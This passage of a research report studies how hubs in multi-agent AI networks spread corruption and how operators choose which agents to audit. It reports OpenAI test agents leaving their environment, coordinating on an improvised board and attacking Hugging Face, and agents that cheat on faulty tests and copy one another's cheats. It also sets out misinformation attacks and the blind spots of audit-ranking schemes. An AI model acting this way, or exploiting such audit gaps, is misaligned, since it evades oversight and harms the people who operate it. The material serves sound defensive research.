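Removing agents at random hardly disturbs the network. After a fifth are removed, 78 percent of the original agents are still connected, out of a possible 80 percent. Removing the 1 percent with the highest in-degree does almost as little damage. But removing the 1 percent with the highest out-degree, about 400 agents, cuts off more than 9,000 others.

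The contrast between errors and attacks therefore appears in a real network of agents that fails the strict test for a power law. But Moltbook does not reach a clear breaking point. Even the worst attack in the table leaves 15 percent of the agents connected after a fifth have been removed, while the scale-free network simulated in 2000 broke up after losing about 18 percent of its nodes. Moltbook is harder to break because it has many more links per agent.

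Sodano and colleagues may overstate the role of the heavy commenters, which they interpret as bridges that hold the platform together. In the same data, at least a quarter of the accounts had written no comments, and one account had written more than 120,000. Many agents probably belong to the giant component only because a mass commenter once replied to one of their posts. Holtz found that 34 percent of messages on the platform were exact duplicates of others, so some of these links may carry little more than spam.

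Li and colleagues tested whether commenting on a post affected the agent that commented. They compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, and found that the later posts were, on average, no closer in meaning to that post. The agents may lose nothing if the links formed by these comments are cut.

The experiment also ignored the direction of links. If every link is treated as two-way, the giant component contains 99.9 percent of the agents. If paths must follow the direction of the links, the largest group in which every agent can reach every other has 13,369 agents, or 33.5 percent. This smaller group matters more for content that travels in one direction, but the removal table does not show how quickly an attack would break it up.

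A bigger limitation is that agents on Moltbook comment rather than work together on a job. If a commenter disappears, a thread gets shorter, but no other agent is waiting for its output. If a lead disappears in the ten-agent example, the orchestrator loses the results of three or four workers. So although Moltbook is good evidence that agents that choose their own contacts can produce hubs, it is weak evidence about how losing those hubs would affect a shared task.

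### Hubs that change from day to day

Hub-first auditing needs a list of hubs, and on Moltbook that list may soon be out of date. Li and colleagues built a separate graph for each day and scored agents by PageRank, which counts the attention an agent receives and gives more weight to attention from agents who receive a lot. They sorted the scores, found the largest gap between neighbouring scores, and called every agent above it a supernode. There were fewer than ten supernodes each day, and the agents in that group changed from day to day.

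The agents could not identify any leaders either. Li and colleagues published 45 posts in which a newcomer asked for accounts to follow, posts to read or general orientation. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

The method probably overstates the turnover somewhat. One gap between scores is always the largest, so the rule identifies supernodes even on a day without dominant agents, and a small change in the scores can move the cut-off. The daily graphs also varied in size, from 7,783 agents on 3 February to 23,262 the next day. PageRank scores agents by the attention they receive, so the result does not rule out a stable group of mass commenters, whose removal did the most damage in Sodano and colleagues' experiment.

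Some advantages did last. Price and colleagues found that by 8 February the earliest quarter of agents to post had averaged 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. The early agents' extra time to collect upvotes explains part of the difference.

An auditor with a fixed list of the most influential agents would soon be checking agents that had lost their influence. Updating the list daily would help only with agents that stay around. Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last observed action was two and a half minutes. On a network like this, the auditor would have to rank agents as their messages arrive, or rank them by lasting features such as permissions instead of by traffic.

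### Systems that someone designed

In most systems built for a task, a developer decides which agents can exchange messages, and the same agent remains the orchestrator until somebody changes the design. A list of hubs can therefore stay valid for as long as the agents follow the design.

There is little evidence on the size of such systems, and much of it comes from companies describing their own products. The examples below are systems from earlier in this report and the agent societies that Li and colleagues list for comparison.

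| System | Number of agents | Shape | Who chooses the links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical company use in the Australian government study | 2 | Chain | Developer |
| Star used in the attack tests | 6 | Star | Researchers |
| Cursor's coding system | Hundreds | Tree of planners and workers | Developer, then planners |
| Generative Agents, a simulated town | 25 | Open interaction | Agents |
| Project Sid, a simulated society | About 1,000 | Open interaction | Agents |
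| Chirper.ai, a social platform | About 65,000 | Open interaction | Agents |
| Moltbook | About 2.6 million registered | Heavy-tailed | Agents |

The table is not a representative sample, but it suggests that the task systems are much smaller than the social platforms and have simpler shapes. Trees may become more common as jobs grow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts for an investigation in the summer of 2026. Those agents often managed large nested trees of sub-agents.

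In a designed tree, the largest degree depends mainly on how many workers a developer or planner assigns to one lead, and the amount of text the lead can read caps it. Adding leads makes the system larger without making any lead a bigger hub. On an open platform, a busy agent can keep adding contacts, so the largest hub can grow with the network.

The argument over power laws has no practical meaning for networks of fewer than about 50 agents, because Broido and Clauset's three strictest categories of scale-free network require about 50 nodes in the tail of the degree distribution alone.

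### A network that nobody designed

Agents can also create links that are not in the design. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

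OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, so the designed work graph had no links. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly over a message board they improvised on shared infrastructure. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message.

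A link between agents is hard to define on a message board. If a link joins any two agents that can read each other's posts, then 1,200 agents form about 719,000 linked pairs. Every agent has the same degree, so none is a hub. If a link requires a message addressed to a particular agent, the graph is much sparser. METR counted 24,778 such messages, enough to link at most about 3 percent of the pairs.

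The agents themselves made the traffic more selective over time. On 10 July, one of them found the top level of the board too crowded and created a personal inbox. Others copied the idea.

Some agents became coordinators. One of them sent roughly 20 percent of all work assignments on 9 July, but only about 5 percent by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators took on more. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence extended beyond its direct contacts. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The percentages are rough because METR used automated methods to classify the messages. They show centralisation that shifted within two days, but they are not evidence of a power law.

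The 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity on the board then fell sharply, although another agent had become an important coordinator by the 13th. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the 11, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so the fall in activity can't be used to measure how much the group depended on its coordinators.

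An auditor who relied on the design would have seen 1,200 agents, each with a degree of zero, and could not have used degree to decide which to check first. To find the coordinators, the auditor would have needed the actual messages, and even those could mislead because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had written a message. METR could trace almost any message to its author, but only because it also had the agents' full transcripts.

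OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the service that hosted it, but some agents also exchanged files elsewhere. An auditor who ranked agents from that board alone would have missed the links made outside it.

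## Losing a hub and having a hub corrupted

Percolation theory describes *removal*, in which a node stops taking part. An attacker who takes over an AI agent usually has no reason to switch it off, so *corruption* is more likely, in which the agent stays connected and passes on bad content.

Extra links help when a hub is removed, because they give the remaining agents other ways to reach one another. But if the hub is corrupted instead, the same links give bad content more ways to spread, so the well-connected networks that held together best in the deletion experiments could do worst.

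If lead A in the ten-agent example goes silent, the orchestrator can notice and react. If an attacker corrupts lead A, the orchestrator still gets a full report in the usual format, and the four workers may get altered instructions. Isolating the corrupted lead leaves the orchestrator with a missing lead instead, which is usually an improvement, but an auditor who isolates a healthy lead by mistake removes a working agent.

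### Lost messages and wrong messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, compared the two kinds of failure in more than 29,000 runs. With no attacker involved, they disrupted single messages between agents arranged in a sequence, a hierarchy or a flat layout that often gave an agent a second path to the information it needed.

The layouts differed most at the step where one agent sends its evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. When that message never arrived, the flat layout's success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than that of the other two. When it arrived with corrupted content, the advantage shrank to about 42 points. A second path still helps when content is wrong, but less so, probably because the receiving agent must then choose between two versions.

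Recovery failed when the same fault affected every path to the evidence. A corrupted hub comes close to that case, because every path between two outer agents in a star network runs through the hub.

Wrong messages are also harder to notice. Among the failures with complete records, 21 percent gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share was 76 percent when a message arrived with part of its content missing.

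More links do seem to help against ordinary mistakes. *ResMAS* (2026) found that resilience to agents' errors generally rises with the number of agents and links. If agents make mistakes independently, other agents can outvote them. An agent that repeats the same falsehood in every round is a different problem, which a model from social science describes well.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Friedkin and Johnsen published their model in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Each agent repeatedly averages its neighbours' views with its own current view and its starting view. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* applies the model to AI agents, with this rule for each round:

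$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent *i*'s belief after round $t$, such as the probability it gives to a particular answer, and $s_i$ is its starting belief. The stubbornness $\gamma$ is the weight on the starting belief. The resistance $\alpha$ divides the remaining weight between the agent's current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of agent *i*'s attention that goes to neighbour *j*, and these shares add up to 1 across its neighbours.

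In the six-agent star, each agent's belief is the probability it gives to a false answer. The five honest agents start at 0, and the attacker stays at 1 whatever the others say. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an honest agent's new belief is 20 percent its starting belief, 40 percent its current belief and 40 percent its neighbours' average.

If the attacker is the hub, each outer agent has only the attacker as a neighbour. After one round its belief is

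$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

If the attacker is a leaf (one of the outer agents), the hub has one neighbour at 1 and four at 0. Their average is 0.2, so the hub moves to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The other four leaves receive only the hub's value, which was still 0, so they stay at 0 until the next round.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' mean belief after one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
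| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub of the star | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Any agent in a complete graph | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Leaf of the star | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In a complete graph every agent hears every other, so the attacker reaches everyone directly but is only one voice in five. An attacker at a leaf is also one voice in five, and its message reaches the other leaves only through the hub, which partly resists it. The paper proves that this order of the three positions holds for any star or complete graph of three or more agents, provided the honest agents are equally open to influence and give the attacker the same weight.

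If the honest agents divide their attention equally, a corrupted leaf's effect shrinks towards zero as more honest agents join the star. A corrupted hub still brings every leaf to 0.67, because the leaves are connected only to the hub.

Position affects the final outcome only because the honest agents keep some attachment to their starting views. If they keep none ($\gamma = 0$), a single agent that never changes its view eventually converts all the others, even from a leaf, though it takes longer from there.

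The ten-agent example shows why the average belief can be the wrong thing to measure. With the same settings, a corrupted lead A brings the other nine agents to an average of 0.37, while a corrupted orchestrator brings them only to 0.17. But the average leaves out the fact that the orchestrator writes the final output. When the attacker controls only lead A, the orchestrator's belief settles at 0.36. The model also weights each agent's neighbours equally, which gives the orchestrator little influence because it is one of five neighbours for lead A and one of four for lead B. Equal weights are unrealistic for a hierarchy, in which leads are supposed to follow the orchestrator's instructions.

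### One corrupted agent among a few

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested the model on groups of agents built from six language models. The agents discussed commonsense questions and choices of software tool for ten rounds, and reported their probabilities after each round. The researchers fitted the model's formula to these reports afterwards, and it accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the language model and the task. Fitted to only the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in the last three.

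They measured attack success on the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at the end of a discussion without an attacker. The success rate is the share of honest agents that started such a question with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. With six agents, it averaged 0.33 in a complete graph, between the 0.65 for the hub of a star and the 0.24 for a leaf. The rates varied a lot between language models, but their order stayed the same. The leaf rate is not negligible, particularly because a star has many leaves and an attacker may find one of them easier to reach than the hub.

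*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. The researchers planted a single false statement in star-shaped systems built with LangGraph and CrewAI, two widely used software frameworks.

| Framework | Spread from the hub | Spread from a leaf | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |

An error at a leaf reaches the other workers only if the hub adopts it, so a healthy hub works as a filter. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) likewise found that in groups of four, a single leader limited the spread of errors, while a complete graph amplified them. An operator who removed the hub to get rid of a weak point would also lose this filter.

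The 2024 study also found that roles matter when two agents are faulty. A team solving maths problems scored 28 percent with no faulty agent and 20 percent with a faulty solver. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14 percent, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 12 percent. With a different method of making agents faulty, the score was 14 percent with the critic and only 2 percent with the planner.

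Xie and colleagues also derive a counterpart to the percolation threshold. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent adopts an error from one neighbour in one round, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops an error it has adopted. A small error grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the grid of links $A$. It is higher when the links give an error more ways to come back round and reinforce itself. With two-way links, it is about 2.2 for a six-agent star and 5 for a six-agent complete graph. Extra links make it easier for an error to grow, whereas in percolation theory they make it harder for the network to fall apart.

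The leaf results show a weakness in this formula, which uses the same $\beta$ for every link. For a star, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.67 and $\delta$ at zero. If workers persuaded the hub at that rate, it would adopt a worker's error within a round or two, and the error would then spread to all the agents. This seldom happened in the tests, so the hub presumably gave the workers' messages much less weight than the workers gave to the hub's.

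Networks with the same shape can also differ in how vulnerable they are. The LangGraph and CrewAI systems are both star networks, but in a separate set of attacks from influential positions, the LangGraph system produced the attacker's result in 98 to 100 percent of runs and the CrewAI system in 32 to 52 percent.

### More links or a more central attacker?

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that better-connected systems are more vulnerable. They made one of six agents spread misinformation and measured the accuracy of the other five. After ten rounds, accuracy on simple facts had fallen from 93 to 84 percent in a chain, and from 95 to 67 percent in a layout they call a star.

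However, the attacker's position changed along with the layout. Yu and colleagues publish each attacker's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for an agent whose neighbours are themselves well connected. The scores fit an attacker at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. (The published measurements of the star also fit a hub whose five outer agents form a ring, with ten links instead of five.)

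Across the five layouts, the rank correlation between the attacker's centrality and the group's final accuracy was −0.90 both for facts and for commonsense questions. We would expect a strong negative correlation if central attackers do more harm, although Yu and colleagues concluded that the centrality score predicts safety poorly. The complete graph has the most links, yet on facts it did better than the star, the tree and the ring. The attacker's position therefore explains these results better than the number of links does.

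The pattern disappeared on maths problems, where all five layouts ended between 83 and 86 percent and the complete graph came first. Biased and harmful content barely spread in any layout, apparently because the honest agents recognised it. An attacker who controls a hub can therefore reach many agents and still fail to influence them.

### Committed minorities among 10,000 agents

Six agents are too few to show how hubs of different sizes compare. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which two linked agents each choose one of two words and succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. No agent has any incentive to create a shared convention, but one usually emerges.

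Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much. Instead, the simulated agents followed tables that gave the probability of each word for every possible memory. Earlier research had extracted these tables from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

Passaro and colleagues started with a population that agreed on one word, then made some agents always use the other word. They looked for the smallest share of these *committed* agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. Each combination of network and placement has 88 results, from four models, eleven word pairs and two directions for each pair. The medians were as follows.

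| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random | At low-degree nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heterogeneous (exponent 2.5) | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Near-homogeneous (exponent 5) | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the heterogeneous network, an attacker who targets hubs needs about 260 agents instead of 1,600. The two networks also differ in the same way as in the deletion experiments. The network with large hubs resists randomly placed agents better than the near-homogeneous one, but far fewer are enough to overcome it when they are placed at the hubs.

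A short calculation suggests that the population tips when committed agents hold a large enough share of the conversations. The threshold is 2.5 percent of agents if they are the ones with the most links, 16 percent if they are chosen at random, and 35 percent if they are the ones with the fewest links. Each of these groups holds about 16 percent of all link ends, because the most connected agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6. On the near-homogeneous network, all three thresholds come to about 13 percent of link ends. Targeting hubs would therefore save an attacker effort if each agent took the same effort to corrupt, but not if the effort rose with the number of links. Auditing hubs would likewise save no effort if the auditor had to read every message they send.

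The results varied widely around the medians. For committed agents at the hubs of the heterogeneous network, the mean was 9.0 percent, more than three times the median, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. Across all the tests, 27 cases required at least 95 percent of the population to be committed. In seven of them, the convention changed only when every agent was committed, and all seven had the committed agents at low-degree nodes.

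In 15 other cases, all involving Llama and one of two word pairs, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In six other Llama word pairs, between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000 could overturn the less favoured word, too few for the method to measure a difference between positions. No case reversed the order of hubs, random nodes and low-degree nodes.

The game is also much simpler than real work. Neither word is correct, so an agent has no facts to check and no reason beyond habit to resist. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model's terms, the agents have no fixed starting belief to return to. Agents that can run a test or look up a source should be harder to tip, though the experiment does not measure by how much.

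### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Corruption can also begin inside a system. Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report the problem if they could not finish. Agents that wrote such code anyway were counted as cheating.

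Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the networks where honest agents posted no warnings, 11 percent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted agent began cheating, and 30 percent did so three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

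Vaid planted the first cheater in these networks, but agents in smaller teams began cheating without a planted cheater. When told in their instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work.

Every agent in the large networks had six neighbours, so there were no hubs, and an auditor who ranked agents by degree would have had no reason to pick one over another. Corruption can spread without a hub. A hub would probably speed it up, but Vaid did not test that.

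In another of the experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. An audit that labels bad work without removing it from view may therefore leave much of the damage in place. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting the rejected code would stop the spread. Warnings helped. When honest agents in the large networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without the messages.

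The spread of cheating depended heavily on the model and the task. All the network experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate test, 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and all of them reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### No layout is safest everywhere

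Although a corrupted hub can do so much damage, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, found no general rule that stars are less safe than teams whose agents talk to one another directly. They gave harmful requests to a single agent and to teams arranged as a star, a chain or a mesh (agents communicating as peers without a coordinator). The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

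| Layout | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest layout for browser tasks and the safest of the three team layouts for coding and desktop tasks. The desktop result is weak because the star and the chain differed by only three tasks out of 44. The reversal between browser and coding tasks is much too large to dismiss on those grounds.

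Hagag and colleagues suggest that risk depends on how much of the original request each agent sees. In the browser star, the orchestrator split a harmful job into small steps, such as clicking a button, that looked harmless to the agents carrying them out. In the mesh, each agent saw the whole goal and could refuse. In the coding chain, a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. Hagag and colleagues say in a later summary that they cannot yet separate this mechanism from other differences between the tasks, and that a design they did not try might be universally safe.

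The study is good evidence against ranking layouts, but it does not contradict the experiments on hubs. Its attacker was a user making a harmful request, and no agent inside the system was corrupted. It also compared whole layouts, while the hub experiments compared positions within a layout. The model often mattered more than layout or position. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any layout, and none of the coding tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, notes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, protocols and roles.

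Passaro and colleagues' results also support a stronger conclusion about position than about layout. Committed agents were never less effective at hubs than at random or low-degree nodes. But when they were placed at random, the ranking of networks from easiest to hardest to overturn matched the expected order in only five of eight combinations of model and direction. An operator can therefore expect a corrupted hub to do more damage than a corrupted outer agent in the same system, but has much less reason to expect a layout without a hub to be safer.

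## What makes an agent worth auditing

If a corrupted hub usually does more damage than a corrupted outer agent, an operator who can audit only a few agents has good reason to look for the hubs. Ranking by degree puts both leads in the ten-agent example ahead of the orchestrator, and more complex centrality scores correct this order only sometimes. All these measures are based on an agent's position in the network, but an agent can be worth auditing for reasons that have little to do with position.

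### Three centralities and their sum

In MAS-Shield, Wang and colleagues score each agent by adding three centralities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a system of $n$ agents, the degree centrality of agent $i$ is its number of links $k_i$ as a share of the most it could have:

$$D(i) = \frac{k_i}{n-1}$$

*Betweenness* measures how often the agent lies on the shortest path between two others:

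$$B(i) = \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from agent $s$ to agent $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. The sum runs over all $(n-1)(n-2)$ ordered pairs of other agents, so $(s,t)$ and $(t,s)$ count separately.

*Closeness* is the reciprocal of the agent's average distance to the others, where $d(i,j)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $i$ to $j$:

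$$C(i) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_j d(i,j)}$$

The hub of a star scores 1 on all three, so the highest possible sum is 3.

In the ten-agent example, lead A has 5 of 9 possible links. The other nine agents form 72 ordered pairs. The 20 pairs among the orchestrator, lead B and lead B's workers can connect without lead A, and the other 52 can connect only through it. Lead A is one link from five agents, two from lead B and three from each of lead B's three workers, for a total distance of 16. The same steps give the rest of the table.

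| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead A | 5/9 = 0.56 | 52/72 = 0.72 | 9/16 = 0.56 | 1.84 |
| Lead B | 4/9 = 0.44 | 42/72 = 0.58 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 1.53 |
| Orchestrator | 2/9 = 0.22 | 40/72 = 0.56 | 9/16 = 0.56 | 1.34 |
| Workers A1 to A4 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 | 9/24 = 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Workers B1 to B3 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 | 9/26 = 0.35 | 0.46 |

An operator who can audit three agents would check the orchestrator and both leads, but one who can audit only two would check the leads and skip the orchestrator, which makes the final decision.

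This ranking is sensitive to how we weight the three measures, and the theory gives no reason to weight them equally. If we leave out degree, the orchestrator (1.12) overtakes lead B (1.08). But no choice of weights puts the orchestrator above lead A, which scores at least as high on every measure.

The shape of the tree matters even more. If the same ten agents were arranged as an orchestrator over three leads with two workers each, the orchestrator would rank first with a score of 1.68, and each lead would score 1.22. In the larger hierarchy described earlier, with a root planner, ten subplanners and 200 workers, the root scores 1.46 and each subplanner 0.64, although each subplanner has twice as many links as the root. The summed score is therefore most likely to miss a coordinating agent that has only one or two agents directly below it.

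Direction also changes the scores. If we count only the results that travel up the tree, lead A lies on four paths between other agents and lead B on three, but the orchestrator lies on none because every path ends there. Its betweenness is therefore zero, the same as a worker's. Betweenness measures what an agent relays, but much of the harm an orchestrator can do comes from what it writes itself. A simple alternative is to count how many agents can send content to each agent, directly or through others. This gives nine for the orchestrator, four for lead A and three for lead B, which is the order we want here.

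### Why other measures disagree

Network scientists have proposed many other ways to find important nodes. These methods often identify different nodes because they measure different kinds of importance, none of which is quite what an auditor needs to measure.

Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, wanted to know which single infected person would start the largest epidemic. They simulated outbreaks on real networks, including friendships among 3.4 million members of the site LiveJournal and contacts between patients in Swedish hospitals. They ranked people by *k-shell*, which measures how deep in the network's core a node sits. They calculated it by removing every node with one link, then any node left with one link or none, until no such nodes remained. The removed nodes form shell 1. Repeating the procedure for nodes with two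 links or fewer gives shell 2, and so on.

A person's shell predicted the size of the outbreak better than degree did, and betweenness was the worst predictor of the three. Many hubs sat at the edge of the network, where their outbreaks died out. But when several people started an outbreak at once, those with the most links spread it further than those in the deepest shells, because people in the core are close together and tend to infect the same contacts. An auditor who expects one corrupted agent might therefore want a different list from one who expects five.

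In a hierarchy, the method gives all the agents the same rank. Removing the workers leaves each lead with one link, and removing the leads then leaves the orchestrator with none, so all ten agents end up in shell 1. The same happens in any tree or star. The method can distinguish agents only in networks with loops, such as Moltbook.

*Collective influence* was designed to find the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up a network. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, give node $i$ the score

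$$\mathrm{CI}_\ell(i) = (k_i - 1) \sum_{j} (k_j - 1)$$

where the sum runs over the nodes exactly $\ell$ links away from $i$. A node with few links can score highly if it is surrounded by hubs. Morone and Makse call these "weak nodes" and found that they often outrank hubs. On a network of Twitter users, the number of removals that was enough to break up the network when chosen by collective influence still left 30 to 70 percent of it connected when chosen by degree or several other common scores. One reason is that many hubs link to one another, so removing several of them cuts off fewer users than their degrees suggest.

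The orchestrator in the ten-agent example is a weak node in this sense. With $\ell = 1$, it scores $1 \times (4 + 3) = 7$, while lead A scores 4 and lead B scores 3. With $\ell = 2$, both leads score 12 and the orchestrator scores 0, because the only agents two links away from it are workers, which have only one link each. Morone and Makse recommend larger values of $\ell$ for large networks. In a system this small, the choice of $\ell$ determines whether the orchestrator ranks first or ties for last.

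A ranking can also go out of date as nodes disappear. Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, removed nodes from a network of physicists who had written papers together, from a map of Internet traffic and from four kinds of simulated network. They ranked nodes by degree or betweenness, either once at the start or again after every removal. Removing nodes by the updated ranking often did more damage. In the ten-agent example, removing lead A leaves the orchestrator with a single link and a betweenness of zero, so lead B is clearly next.

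That procedure suits an attacker who deletes nodes, but an agent that passes an audit stays in the system with all its links. The recalculated ranking makes sense for an auditor only if the audit of lead A also catches everything bad that passes through lead A. Even then, the audit would miss bad content that starts at the orchestrator and goes straight to lead B.

Several agents can also have the same score. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) picks monitors for industrial control networks by adding up the centralities of each possible set, and reports that several sets often tie. An operator choosing a fourth agent to audit in the ten-agent system would have the same problem, because lead A's four workers all score 0.49. Their scores would be the same even if only one of them could browse the web.

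### Position, authority, exposure and suspicion

People call an agent "influential" when it has many contacts, makes the decisions, or has given advice that others followed. For auditing, it helps to separate four properties.

An agent's *position* is where it sits in the work graph. Its *authority* is what it can do or approve, such as running commands, spending money or signing off on the final output. Its *exposure* is how much material it reads from outside the system, where an attacker can plant content without controlling any agent. *Suspicion* is evidence that the agent has already gone wrong.

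Two agents with the same position can have very different authority. If the operator lets worker B2 delete files but lets worker B3 only read them, their centrality scores are still identical. Authority can also be shared in ways that the work graph does not record. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes between proposing a protected action, authorising it and carrying it out, and measures security by the smallest number of qualified signers an attacker would have to compromise. In the ten-agent system, that number is two if a payment needs the approval of both leads and one if either lead can approve it alone, although the links are the same in both cases. The scheme does not check whether the signers are right, so a false claim still gets through if enough compromised signers approve it.

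*SoK* concludes that routing and role assignment can change how much authority an attacker can reach, and notes that many experiments keep both constant.

The most exposed agents are often not the most central. Systems commonly have workers read web pages, emails and documents, and workers are the least central agents in a hierarchy. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, found that a compromise can begin at agents that read outside material and spread inward to agents with more privileges.

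All four properties matter because the value of an audit depends on both the likelihood of a compromise and the damage it would do. If $p_i$ is the chance that agent $i$ is compromised and $h_i$ is the resulting harm, a perfect audit of that agent prevents an expected harm of

$$p_i h_i$$

Position and authority mostly affect $h_i$. Exposure affects $p_i$ before the work starts, and suspicion changes the estimate of $p_i$ during it. A centrality score is at best an estimate of $h_i$, so an auditor who uses it alone implicitly assumes every agent is equally likely to be compromised.

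That assumption can lead to auditing the wrong agent first, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose worker A1 browses the web and has a 20 percent chance of being compromised in a given round, while the orchestrator reads nothing from outside and has a 1 percent chance of being compromised directly. Using the harm values of 2 and 10, the expected harm is 0.4 from the worker and 0.1 from the orchestrator.

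The comparison changes if a compromise can spread between agents. Suppose that a quarter of A1 compromises reach the orchestrator, raising the total harm from 2 to 10. The average harm from a compromised A1 is then 4, and auditing A1 prevents 0.8. Auditing the orchestrator prevents 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from stopping compromises that began at A1. Auditing A1 is still better, but by a much smaller ratio, and auditing the orchestrator would be the better choice if, say, A1's output cost three times as much to audit.

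These estimates treat $p_i$ as fixed. That is reasonable for accidents and for attackers who plant content widely and wait, but not for an attacker who studies the audits.

### Measuring influence instead of inferring it

An auditor can judge an agent's influence by whether other agents used its messages, rather than guess it from the agent's links. *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate language model to score each message 1 if it supported the receiving agent's next output, −1 if it conflicted with that output and 0 if it made little difference. A calculation resembling PageRank then worked backwards from the final answer, so that an agent also earned credit for influencing agents that in turn shaped the result.

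The method flagged agents whose total score was far from everyone else's. A corrupted agent's score is unusually high if it fools the group and unusually low if the group rejects it. The method identified the corrupted agent in 91 percent of cases with five equal agents and in 93 percent with five answering agents and two evaluators. However, it could also flag an honest agent that is right when the others are wrong, since that agent's score would be unusual too.

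Links between agents can be ranked in a similar way. *MESA* (2026) scores the links using the shape of the graph and the routes that harmless test tasks take through it, then protects as many of the top-scoring links as the budget allows. For lead A, which has five links, this could mean checking only its reports to the orchestrator.

### Following suspicion along the messages

PropGuard looks for signs of an attack and then follows them from agent to agent. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, build a graph with a separate point for each agent in each round of work. An arrow joins two points if the later one used a message from the earlier one, or if both belong to the same agent. The method then takes four steps:

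1. A small model reads only the agents' responses and estimates how risky each point is.
2. Starting from the riskiest points, an inspector model explores their neighbours. It sees the messages, memory and tool results at each point, and decides whether to continue and in which direction.
3. A language model checks each point that the inspector collected, and decides whether it is harmful and where the harm came from.
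4. The system repairs the sources and reruns the later steps that depended on them.

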